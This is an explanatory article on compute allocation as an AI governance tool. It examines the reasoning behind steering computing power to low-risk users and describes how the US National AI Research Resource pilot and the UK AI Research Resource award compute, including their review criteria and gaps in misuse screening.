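# Compute allocation as a governance tool: directing AI resources to groups unlikely to misuse them

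## What compute allocation is and the argument for it

Compute allocation means steering artificial intelligence (AI) by deciding who gets computing power. The allocator may be an agency, a review panel, a minister or a company. It gives more computing power to people and projects it expects to use it well, and less to those it expects to misuse it. Examples include free supercomputer time for university researchers, subsidised chips for start-ups, early access for security teams to AI models that can find software flaws, and export rules that let some countries buy chips freely and others hardly at all.

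Compute allocation belongs to a wider field, compute governance, which treats computing power as a tool of AI policy. A central text is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers from academia, civil society and industry. Several of them worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Four of the nineteen call suspicion about this connection healthy in a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), and warn that no author necessarily endorses every statement in the paper.

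### Compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are industrial buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems.

Compute is measured in operations, which are single arithmetical steps. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, and a training run's size is the total number it uses. Cloud companies often bill by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, and awards of compute usually come in the same unit. A calculation by Sastry and colleagues connects these measures. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The H100, a leading AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, of which a training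 run might achieve 30% in practice. Training GPT-4 on H100s would therefore take about 19 million GPU-hours, or 39 days on 20,000 chips. At $5.60 per GPU-hour, an estimated price for customers who commit to three years, that would cost about $105 million. The paper puts the minimum cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $100 million, but such a run is five times the size of GPT-4's and would cost more than $500 million by the same arithmetic. The prices date from early 2024 or before.

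A model acquires its abilities in training, when chips process a large body of text, images or other data and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model, called inference, means computing an answer to an input such as a question. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, and one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. But popular services answer so many requests that inference takes more compute in total. The available estimates are old and rough: Google put inference at 60% of the energy its machine-learning work used between 2019 and 2021, while Nvidia and Amazon gave shares of 80% to 90%. An allocator can therefore offer a large block of chips for a limited period to train a model, or a steady supply to run one.

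Meta, Google and Amazon own their chips. Most other developers rent chips from cloud providers, a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China. Private industry holds most AI compute, and academics have fallen far behind.

### Why compute can be allocated

An allocator needs a resource that it can give to one person and withhold from another, and compute fits this need better than any other input to AI. Compute is rival, meaning that a chip running one user's job cannot run another's at the same time. It is excludable, since whoever holds the chip can refuse a user access, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also quantifiable, since an official can count chips, look up their speed and add up the hours of use.

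Data and algorithms are harder to control than compute. Once a researcher publishes a dataset or a method, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Skilled people are scarce, but nobody has a good measure of talent, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to direct people.

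The chips also come from only a few firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. New factories take years to build and cost many billions of dollars, so supply responds slowly to demand. Sastry and colleagues also argue that compute is detectable, because a large AI data centre draws tens of megawatts and is hard to hide. They rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none of these. The ratings are judgements, but it is hard to dispute that compute differs from things anyone can copy.

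Trained models complicate compute allocation. Although compute is a rival good, a model trained with it is non-rival because it is a file of numbers that can be copied as easily as any other file. A developer can still refuse users by keeping the file and offering the model only through a controlled interface, an arrangement known as structured access. This control ends once the developer publishes the file or it leaks.

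### Allocation, visibility and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues define allocation as the ability to influence the course of AI by "changing the distribution of AI capabilities among different actors and projects". They count companies as well as governments among the policymakers who might do this. Their examples have four aims: advancing beneficial uses, spreading access across and within countries, changing the overall pace of AI (for instance through a public reserve that buys chips and releases them gradually), and pooling resources in an international project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

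Positive redistribution gives chosen actors more compute, while negative redistribution makes it harder for chosen actors to get compute. US export controls are the leading example of negative redistribution. The paper applies the two terms to countries, but they fit companies, universities and individuals just as well.

Governments can also use compute for visibility and enforcement, which are easy to confuse with allocation. If a government makes cloud companies report every customer who rents more than a certain amount, it gains visibility, meaning it knows who is using compute and roughly how. If it has a cloud company cut off a customer who broke a safety rule, that is enforcement. Reserving a tenth of the company's chips for hospitals would be allocation. In practice the three overlap. Withholding chips from a known violator is both allocation and enforcement, and an allocator needs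 visibility to find out how recipients used their compute.

The paper calls allocation a "blunt tool for public policy" because it depends on knowing reliably in advance which actors or projects will do good or harm. Real users do some of both and much that is neither, and determined ones find ways around restrictions. The paper suggests reserving compute-based controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. For ordinary harms, policymakers have often preferred fines and penalties after the fact. This caution applies mainly to denying compute, since the case for giving GPU-hours to a cancer researcher does not depend on preventing a catastrophe.

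### Protective technologies first

A good reason to direct compute to groups unlikely to misuse it is that some of them build things that protect everyone else. It is less clear that giving compute to people who are merely harmless makes anyone safer. Compute is rival, meaning that chip time used by one person is unavailable to others, but this matters only if favoured users take up enough of the supply to crowd others out. Otherwise, giving a climate scientist more chips does not stop a criminal from renting some.

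This second argument draws on differential technology development, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned it into a general approach for governments and funders of delaying technologies that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. In a later, peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink (2024) uses the title as the name for the approach. It rests on the idea that the harm from a dangerous technology depends partly on what already exists when it arrives.

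Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the dangerous one, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, and the usual example is solar power in place of coal. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by co-author Sandberg, gives an example in which it is clear which technology should come first. A mature quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working to put new ciphers in place before anyone has one.

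Applied to AI, the principle favours allocating compute to cyberdefence, biosecurity and research on making models safe. Sastry and colleagues also argue for doing this early, because any given capability gets cheaper over time and eventually runs on hardware too common to control. Defences built with today's controllable compute could be ready by then.

The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues say only that both are "sometimes viable". Sandberg gives an example of failed foresight. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work out of the open literature, and American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg argues that foresight is easier when the danger lies in a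 defining feature of the technology or when the technology improves in small steps. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is one of these technologies. An allocator can have some confidence that a tool for patching software will mostly protect people, but much less confidence that a general model will, because it could also write attacks.

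The chapter also argues for preferring gifts of compute to denials. Stopping a dangerous project requires everyone capable of starting it to hold back, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge. A single careless supplier can also undo a denial. Positive redistribution can succeed even when most allocators get it wrong, because a protective project needs only one willing funder.

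### The four premises

The case for compute allocation comes down to four premises. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Compute changes what the recipient can do. In many areas of AI, performance on the training task improves predictably as compute grows, and the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, were either rich in compute or had large grants from those who were. But an award achieves nothing if the recipient would have bought the hours anyway, or has nobody who can use them. The extent to which an award makes possible work that would not otherwise have happened is its additionality. Awards also age. The compute behind notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, and on that trend an award large enough to train such a model would cover one-sixteenth of what its equivalent needed two years later.

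2. The allocator can tell good recipients from bad ones in advance. It has to judge from what it can see beforehand, such as the applicant's employer, record and proposal. A low-risk recipient, someone unlikely to misuse compute or cause a serious accident with it, need not be doing anything especially valuable, and someone doing valuable work need not be careful. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academics and non-profit groups to use subsidised compute well. They still want oversight, because in other fields poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research.

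3. The compute stays with the approved user and the approved use. The failure here is diversion. Smugglers can move chips across borders. Rented compute is easier to keep hold of, since the provider can switch it off, but the provider sees little of the work itself: Heim and colleagues list the number and type of chips, the times at which they run and the amount of internet traffic. From this a provider can often distinguish training from inference, because a model that serves customers needs constant traffic. It cannot read off the purpose of the work. And even perfect control of the chips leaves the trained model, which the recipient may pass on to anyone.

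4. The allocator chooses well, and others can hold it to account. Control over who gets compute is a form of power, and it attracts people who want to use it for themselves. Companies may bend a public body to their own interests, which is regulatory capture, and officials may reward friends or punish critics. A company that allocates has a conflict of its own. Cloud providers earn money from each customer, and Sastry and colleagues would not leave them to decide who qualifies for large amounts of compute, since profit gives them a reason to say yes too often.

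### Cash or compute

Even if all four premises are true, an economist might ask why the allocator doesn't simply give money. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many economists see good theoretical reasons to prefer cash to benefits in kind. Recipients can spend cash on compute or on anything they need more, including salaries, which they can't pay with GPU-hours.

Gadenne and Singhal (2024), reviewing anti-poverty programmes and other direct transfers, give the condition under which the difference matters. Take a laboratory that receives compute worth $1 million. If, given the same sum in cash, it would have spent at least $1 million on compute in any case, the award is as good as cash, because it frees an equal amount of the laboratory's own money. If it would have spent only $400,000 on compute and the rest on staff and data, the award leaves it with $600,000 more compute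 than it wanted, and worse off than cash would have. (Behavioural models complicate the first case, since people do not always treat a benefit in kind as spare money.)

A compute award that is as good as cash changes little about how the laboratory divides its budget between chips and everything else. An allocator who wants to steer AI by changing that division must therefore give the laboratory something it values less than the money. This can be worth doing only if the public gains more from the extra computing than the laboratory loses in flexibility.

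Part of the reply is that markets undervalue public goods such as safety research, which mostly benefits people who never pay for it. This justifies a subsidy but doesn't show that it should consist of chips. Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In Kind*, surveyed the reasons governments give benefits in kind and judged the leading ones to be paternalism and payers' concern about what recipients consume. The second reason applies well to compute, since taxpayers who fund a laboratory for its AI research have an interest in where the money goes. A provider can also withdraw unused GPU-hours more easily than a ministry can recover cash.

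Another standard argument for giving benefits in kind rather than in cash applies poorly to compute. Everyone has a motive to claim to be needy when a government offers cash, whereas a benefit in kind attracts mainly people who have a use for it. A VoxEU column on the welfare state calls this self-targeting. Offering GPU-hours will deter applicants who have nothing to compute, but it won't deter those who want to misuse them, who are the most important applicants to exclude.

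Scarcity is a stronger argument for allocating compute. Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large chip orders, and that academic and non-profit projects struggled to bid against them. Cash grants in such a market go partly into higher prices. Blattman's *Give cash or food?* describes a study in Mexico that measured this effect for food. The programme randomly assigned villages to receive boxes of food trucked in from outside, cash of equal value, or nothing. Prices were lower with food than with cash, which gave consumers a benefit worth 11% of the transfer.

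The benefit depends on new supply. Of the four forms of transfer that *The Form of Transfers* (2024) compares, only one adds directly to local supply. A new public supercomputer does this for a country's researchers, whereas credits to spend with an existing cloud company do not, although they are quicker to set up and need no new institution. Even the supercomputer doesn't increase the world's stock of chips in the short run, because the government buys from the same few suppliers as everyone else. The country's researchers get reserved access, but other buyers wait longer for chips.

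How much longer depends on the size of public purchases relative to private ones. Fugaku, a Japanese national supercomputer for civilian use, cost nearly $1 billion. Sastry and colleagues gathered estimates in early 2024 that a large data centre of the kind that trains leading models cost up to several billion dollars to build, and that about 140 data centres of that size class existed in 2023. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and Fugaku serves scientific computing more than AI, so this compares spending on computing in general. Still, a public programme on Fugaku's scale could not crowd risky users out of the market, though it could determine whether particular projects happen.

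## The United States: compute for academics through the National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free access to computing power, AI models, data and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, leads it with other agencies and with companies that donate resources. It is a clear example of positive redistribution, aimed at people who would struggle to buy this access.

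### From task force to operations centre

Congress started the project with a 2020 law that called for a task force to design the resource. In its January 2023 final report, the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that money, and in January 2024 NSF began a smaller pilot, using machines it already funded and resources that other agencies and companies contributed.

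The Department of Energy, which lends some of the machines, announced the pilot's first awards in May 2024 in *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). By September 2025 the pilot had reached more than 400 research teams and educators, and a year later about 900, in all fifty states. Most of these are research projects, of which NSF counts over 800. NSF also counts more than 25 private-sector partners.

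On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) will receive $35 million over five years and work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The two will run a single web portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply resources. NSF's call for bids to run the centre, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars spending any of the money on the hardware researchers use for their work. The $7 million a year therefore pays for coordinating resources that others supply, and is not comparable with the $2.6 billion that the task force wanted mainly for the resources themselves.

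Congress has not yet passed a law formally establishing NAIRR. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in September 2026 that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to do so earlier in the year. Until such a bill passes, NAIRR depends on NSF's priorities and budget. NSF will review the centre after two years and will continue funding it only if it performs well and money is available.

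The pilot's hardware is modest by commercial standards. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally funded systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related Grace Hopper chips. Training GPT-4 would take these chips about 19 months if they did nothing else, but NSF also allocates some of the pilot's machines through an older programme called ACCESS. The catalogue also includes 472 V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

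Donations add to this supply, but not enough for NAIRR to let a university compete with OpenAI. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. That is about a twentieth of what training GPT-4 required.

### Whether academics lack compute

The case for NAIRR rests on a "compute divide" between universities and industry. One sign of this divide is that private laboratories built every AI system that set a training-compute record between 2016 and 2022, a finding that Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, cite from earlier work. But the compute used for record-setting systems is a poor measure of what an ordinary research group needs.

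In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined more than 170,000 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. They found that large technology firms and elite universities became more prominent at AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning took off, while lower-ranked universities became less prominent. The timing is consistent with an explanation based on compute, but rich firms and famous universities also had more data and could more easily hire the few people who understood the new methods.

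*The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser, Gelles and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 400 AI researchers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that talent was a tighter limit than compute. This weakens the case for a programme that hands out GPU-hours but doesn't refute it. People choose projects that suit the equipment they have, and a researcher who has never had a thousand GPUs may not think to list them as missing.

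Academics can also do more with little hardware than many assume. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) tested how long it takes to train known models on the kind of hardware universities own. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, used 64 GPUs for three days. With better settings, four GPUs could do the same job in 18 days. A doctoral student can wait that long for one run, but a careful experiment might require forty, which would take too long.

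Much useful research doesn't involve training a model from scratch. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane estimate the cost of running a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. The study probably took fewer than 10,000 questions of about 20 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), with answers of similar length, for a total of at most about 400,000 tokens. At OpenAI's price of six cents per thousand tokens, that comes to $24. They round this up to $100 and allow five times that amount for each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States. The total is $9.5 million, about what it cost to train one large model, DeepMind's Gopher, in 2021.

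Groups that train large models face a real shortage of compute, while groups that study existing models face a much milder one. Both also lack people who can use large machines. A NAIRR award helps most when a skilled team has outgrown its own hardware, and the application process selects for such teams.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that detects disease in medical images, one of the pilot's standard examples. The project qualifies because it has an AI component. Everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation with a physical base in the United States, but only a few facilities require citizenship. Non-profits, government agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants are also eligible, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a notice from a federal supercomputing centre near Chicago. The lead researcher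 must apply from an institutional email address.

A team new to large computers can begin with a start-up project. It applies through an online form, with an optional one-page description, and reviewers decide within two weeks. The team gets a capped amount of time on one system for up to three months, mostly to find out how long its computations take.

To apply for a full award, the team writes up to three pages describing its scientific goal, the resources it estimates it will need, the technical help it wants, and its experience. Reviewers care a great deal about the resource estimate. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, compare the reviewer's job to grading a maths problem and give applicants some worked examples.

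One example that they rate as excellent comes from a team planning 200 training runs. Its earlier work showed that each run takes about 500 hours on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. The team splits the runs between two machines, requesting 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours on the other, which has a different type of accelerator. Another team asks for access to a finished model instead of chips. It runs an online service with about a million users a month and wants to add a feature based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it expects to use 50 million tokens of input and 75 million of output each month. It estimates the cost at $1,335 a month (the prices it quotes give $1,375) and requests $16,000 for the year. These are sample requests rather than awards, but they give an idea of the range.

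Proposals can arrive at any time. During the first call, reviewers worked through them every two weeks, as SDSC (2024) announced; they now do so about once a month, with at least two reviewers for each proposal. They apply six criteria:

- fit with the pilot's focus areas
- readiness to start and make progress soon
- technical feasibility
- need for the resources on offer
- the team's relevant experience
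- the estimate and the reasons for it

A matching committee then assigns each successful project to a machine or service, and can reduce the amount it receives. Every organisation that provides resources has a representative on the committee. Teams hear the result within three months of applying, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. They have twelve months to use the award, and must report on their progress and share their results openly. The pilot's website lists each project's lead researcher, abstract and award.

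The pilot uses the question about need to test additionality. Applicants must also declare related grants, which helps reviewers spot a laboratory that could pay for its own compute. But reviewers are judging a prediction, and NSF's published totals count projects supported, not discoveries that the awards made possible. NSF is cautious, writing that the work "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". A fair test would compare the later output of teams that narrowly won awards with that of teams that narrowly lost, and the pilot already holds the names and review results needed to do this.

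### What the process does about misuse

None of the six criteria concerns misuse. Reviewers assess whether a project will work and whether the team needs the machines, but they aren't asked to consider how other people could use the finished model. Applicants must mention export-controlled code and sensitive health data, but this is to find a machine that can handle them lawfully and safely.

The process still deters some kinds of abuse. A fraudster would have to get a job at an eligible institution, persuade two specialists that the project was sound, and accept having it listed on a public website under a real name. Progress reports give the pilot's staff some chance of noticing if the work departs from what was proposed. These checks may well be enough for awards of this size to people whose employers can discipline them.

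Misuse of an honest team's work by others is harder to guard against, and the pilot's openness rules make it harder still. Results must be public, and one of the pilot's focus areas is developing open-source models. NSF has good reasons for this, since taxpayers fund the work and science depends on sharing. But people outside the approved team may then get a model trained with its GPU-hours.

The pilot's priorities have also moved away from protective research. The instructions for its first call gave preference to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. This was close to funding protective technologies first. From May 2024, safety was part of one of thirteen focus areas, and the others included cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing. The list that Michael and Middelkoop presented in September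 2025 has six areas. One of them combines interpretability, security and trust with scientific discovery in general, and the list no longer uses the word "safety". NAIRR still supports safety research, but a safety project no longer has an advantage over a project on new materials.

### The proposals of 2022

While NAIRR was still a plan, Heim and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, asked for a review of misuse. In their comments to the task force, they proposed tiered access to compute, in which projects that received more compute would face more checks.

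A small project would have few obligations. Its leaders would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would do occasional spot checks. A very large project would go through an extended review and agree on how to publish and deploy its model. NAIRR might also require an outside audit, or have experts attack the model to find its weaknesses. Another option would be to release the model to a few dozen researchers first and pay them for each flaw they found.

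Heim and Anderljung chose compute as the trigger because NAIRR can measure it before the work begins. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more good or harm. The stated purpose of a project is less reliable. They cited a drug-discovery tool that researchers showed could also design toxic substances. They suggested setting the thresholds at some fraction of the compute used for the leading models of the day, with lower figures for fields such as protein folding, where the best models are much smaller.

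A threshold of this kind would seldom apply at the pilot's scale. The sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours comes to less than 0.3% of GPT-4's training run, even if all the hours were on H100s. If NAIRR had set the threshold at 1% of that run, a team could have used 190,000 H100-hours without extra review, and the leading models have grown since. The proposal would therefore take little effort to adopt, but the protection it could offer is also limited.

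Compute is also a poor measure of risk when a team starts with an existing model. Fine-tuning, which means training that model further for a particular task, takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. Anderljung and colleagues use this fact to argue that academics should have access to large models. But it also weakens tiered review, because someone could adapt an open model to a harmful purpose with an award that falls below the review threshold. The spot checks might still catch this.

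The proposal to provide access to models deals with this problem better. Anderljung and colleagues wanted NAIRR to build a platform for structured access, where researchers could use large models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Most models would be open to any researcher on the platform, but those with a high potential for misuse would require a separate application. NAIRR could restrict certain queries and watch for suspicious patterns, such as the mass production of political content. It would also host models that academics had trained with its compute, so that they could share the models without releasing the files. Anderljung and colleagues also recommended letting researchers spend their compute budgets on this access and finding ways to involve companies.

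NAIRR has since done part of this. Researchers can request credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and for the inference services of the chip companies Groq and SambaNova. It is unclear how much the proposal influenced this, since OpenAI was already selling access in 2020. The pilot's catalogue does not include the platform itself. Each company runs its own interface and decides what to block, and academics who train a model with NAIRR's compute have no monitored public service for sharing it.

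Access to compute is tiered, but reviewers assess whether a project is feasible, not whether it is dangerous. Full requests get a closer look than start-up projects, and bigger or more complex requests can get more reviewers. The operations centre could change this, because NSF requires it to set security requirements for users, partners and resources. NSF also asked bidders to show experience in research security, but that term usually refers to theft and foreign interference and would have to be read more broadly to include reviewing what models can do. The UK has had a similar debate about its own supercomputers.

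### Dependence on the donors

Companies that supply the models also decide who may study them and on what terms. This is part of a wider objection that predates the pilot. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would entrench the firms it was supposed to counterbalance.

Cloud credits work like other free samples. A laboratory that receives them stores its data on one company's servers and writes its software for that company's tools. When the credits run out, moving elsewhere takes months of work, so the laboratory starts paying. Its students have also learned the tools and keep using them at their next jobs.

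Donors can also influence what gets studied. The pilot has a "deep partnerships" track in which companies work closely with selected projects. In 2025, AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* advertised up to $3.5 million in credits on Microsoft's Azure cloud for work on drug discovery, new materials or chip design. These subjects are worthwhile, but Microsoft also has a commercial interest in chip design.

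Donors can also suspend their contributions. Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues did the same in January 2026. Three of the best-known donors were therefore offering new applicants nothing through those services, at least for a time.

Defenders of NAIRR can answer this objection in several ways. NAIRR stayed open during the pause because the federally funded machines kept running. Applicants who want only those machines can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from its private partners, which matters to anyone whose research might embarrass a donor. The donors also include smaller firms, such as Voltage Park, that compete with the largest ones. And Congress never funded the large public resource in the task force's plan, so many laboratories would have had less to work with if NSF had refused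 the donations.

These replies work well for chips, since a team can move from a company's GPUs to a government's. Both will probably come from Nvidia, though, so a public machine removes dependence on the cloud provider but not on the chip designer. The replies work badly for models, because someone who wants to examine a proprietary model from OpenAI has to go through OpenAI, and no public machine offers a substitute. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that NAIRR might pay developers for access, which would help researchers but also send public money to the firms that worry AI Now. Other public programmes also raise the question of whether companies capture too much of the value.

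### Regional hubs and the National Compute credits

NSF's newest programme, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, relies on outside money even more. NSF announced it on 4 August 2026 with a budget of about $100 million. NSF expects to make around ten awards in each round, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years, and no more than one to any state or group of states. The first proposals are due in November 2026.

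NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) calls for each hub to be a consortium of universities and colleges, preferably with state governments, companies and charities as members. In an unusual division of costs, the consortium has to find all the money for computing, whether it buys or rents machines. NSF pays for engineers to run the systems, specialists to help scientists use them, and training for teachers.

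If CSET's survey is right about talent, this division is sensible. It also covers the salaries that compute awards can't. But a region must have backers before NSF will help. NSF describes access to AI infrastructure as highly uneven across the country, and the states that can most easily raise money for a hub may be those that need one least. Reviewers will try to correct for this by asking how well each plan reaches a wide range of institutions, including small colleges.

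Each consortium will also design its own system for awarding compute to its members. NSF wants to know how that system will work, but none of its criteria for choosing hubs concerns misuse. NSF does improve on the pilot by listing "scientific output attributable to" a hub's resources among its possible measures of success. This is closer to measuring additionality than counting projects is, provided someone works out how to measure that output.

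A much larger donation may bypass this system. In October 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a Politico story, reported that a new company called National Compute planned to give the Trump administration $100 million in computing credits. The credits would go to researchers in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The story relied on two unnamed sources and a working document, and the White House declined to comment. SDSC's deputy director has described NAIRR's operations centre as aligned with the Genesis Mission, but Antena 3's report did not mention any role for NAIRR or its reviewers in distributing the credits.

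The amount is large for public research. At $5.60 per GPU-hour, the price used in the earlier GPT-4 estimate, it would buy about 18 million hours on H100s, compared with the one million hours that Voltage Park promised to NAIRR. Prices have changed since that estimate, and the value of a credit depends on what National Compute charges.

National Compute gathers spare capacity from many suppliers and sells it through a single network. Its backers include the cloud firms Vultr and Crusoe, and it aims to assemble two gigawatts of computing by 2030. Its co-founder Anjney Midha says he wants to see thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which is an argument for spreading compute widely rather than steering it towards careful users. The company also hopes to sell to the government. It is offering federal agencies a service for testing AI models, and each public-sector user gets $100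 of credit to try the network. Users with a government, military or university email address can request access. NAIRR similarly requires applicants to write from an institutional account.

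## The United Kingdom: national AI supercomputers and government priorities

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies in the United Kingdom free time on public AI supercomputers. Like NAIRR, it serves people who would struggle to buy this much computing, but it depends less on donations, and ministers have been more open about steering it towards their priorities. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up AIRR, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, handles most applications. In 2026 a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took over DSIT's role.

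### The machines and the twenty-fold expansion

AIRR started with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is four times as many comparable chips as the NAIRR pilot's five federal systems have combined. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government put £250 million into this first phase.

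In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised more than £1 billion to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. DSIT evidently counts low-precision calculations, which chips perform faster, since Isambard-AI would reach only about 5 exaFLOPS at the H100 speed used in the GPT-4 estimate.

Even a twenty-fold expansion may leave AIRR further behind the leading companies. If the compute behind notable models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousand-fold in five years. DSIT expects demand at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. The technology investor Matt Clifford, who recommended the expansion in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), wrote that the country needed to "run to stand still". In the year to November 2026, AIRR's first machines fell in a world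 ranking of supercomputers, Isambard-AI from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times more powerful with AMD chips (DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful as government backs British AI innovation*). By November AIRR was offering a Cambridge machine called Zenith in place of Dawn. The government has also set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing. In June it announced a further £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030. According to DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £150 million of that is an advance commitment to buy new kinds of chip from start-ups and British designers. Buying from several chip companies makes AIRR less dependent on Nvidia than NAIRR is, although Isambard-AI runs entirely on Nvidia's chips.

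### Routes of access

Applicants choose a route according to how much compute they need and who they are. All projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any sector, including first-time users | Up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams in any sector | 50,000 to 150,000 |
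| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | Researchers and firms in priority fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and firms in priority fields | 50,000 to 1,400,000 |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government considers strategic | Up to 1,000,000 |

The small Gateway awards let a team test whether its software works on a supercomputer before it asks for more compute. UKRI (2025) expected Innovator applicants to have already used a Gateway award. If they hadn't, UKRI treated the first month as a trial and withheld the full award until they had shown that their plan was feasible. This limits waste. Staff could also ask about misuse during the trial, but UKRI uses it only to test whether the project will work.

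### The AI for Science call

The UK government opened its first large scientific call on 21 November 2025 and gave applicants a month to respond. The *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered awards of 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours in materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies. It also invited proposals for AI systems that could eventually make scientific discoveries on their own. The largest award would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about seven and a half days.

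Suppose a university group wants to train a model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor. The university is eligible, as a charity, a public research body or a UK-registered business would be, and the applicants must stay in the UK for the length of the project. The group fills in an online form with basic details, which nobody scores, and attaches a longer application. A panel of AI researchers, other scientists and supercomputing specialists from outside the government then judges it on four criteria:

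- fit with a priority area, and credible results
- high ambition, or a significant opportunity that would not exist without AIRR
- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that progress now depends on having more
- ethics and responsible research

The second and third criteria test additionality more directly than NAIRR's question about need. They also favour teams that have already used some compute, since a group that has never used GPUs can't show that it has outgrown them. The Gateway route partly makes up for this by letting newcomers build a record.

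The ethics criterion has no equivalent in NAIRR's list. But "responsible research" is a broad heading that can cover patient consent, biased data and energy use as well as misuse of the finished model, and the call does not mention misuse. It also does not describe any security check on applicants or any duty to report on results. UKRI could still include such duties in the terms of an award.

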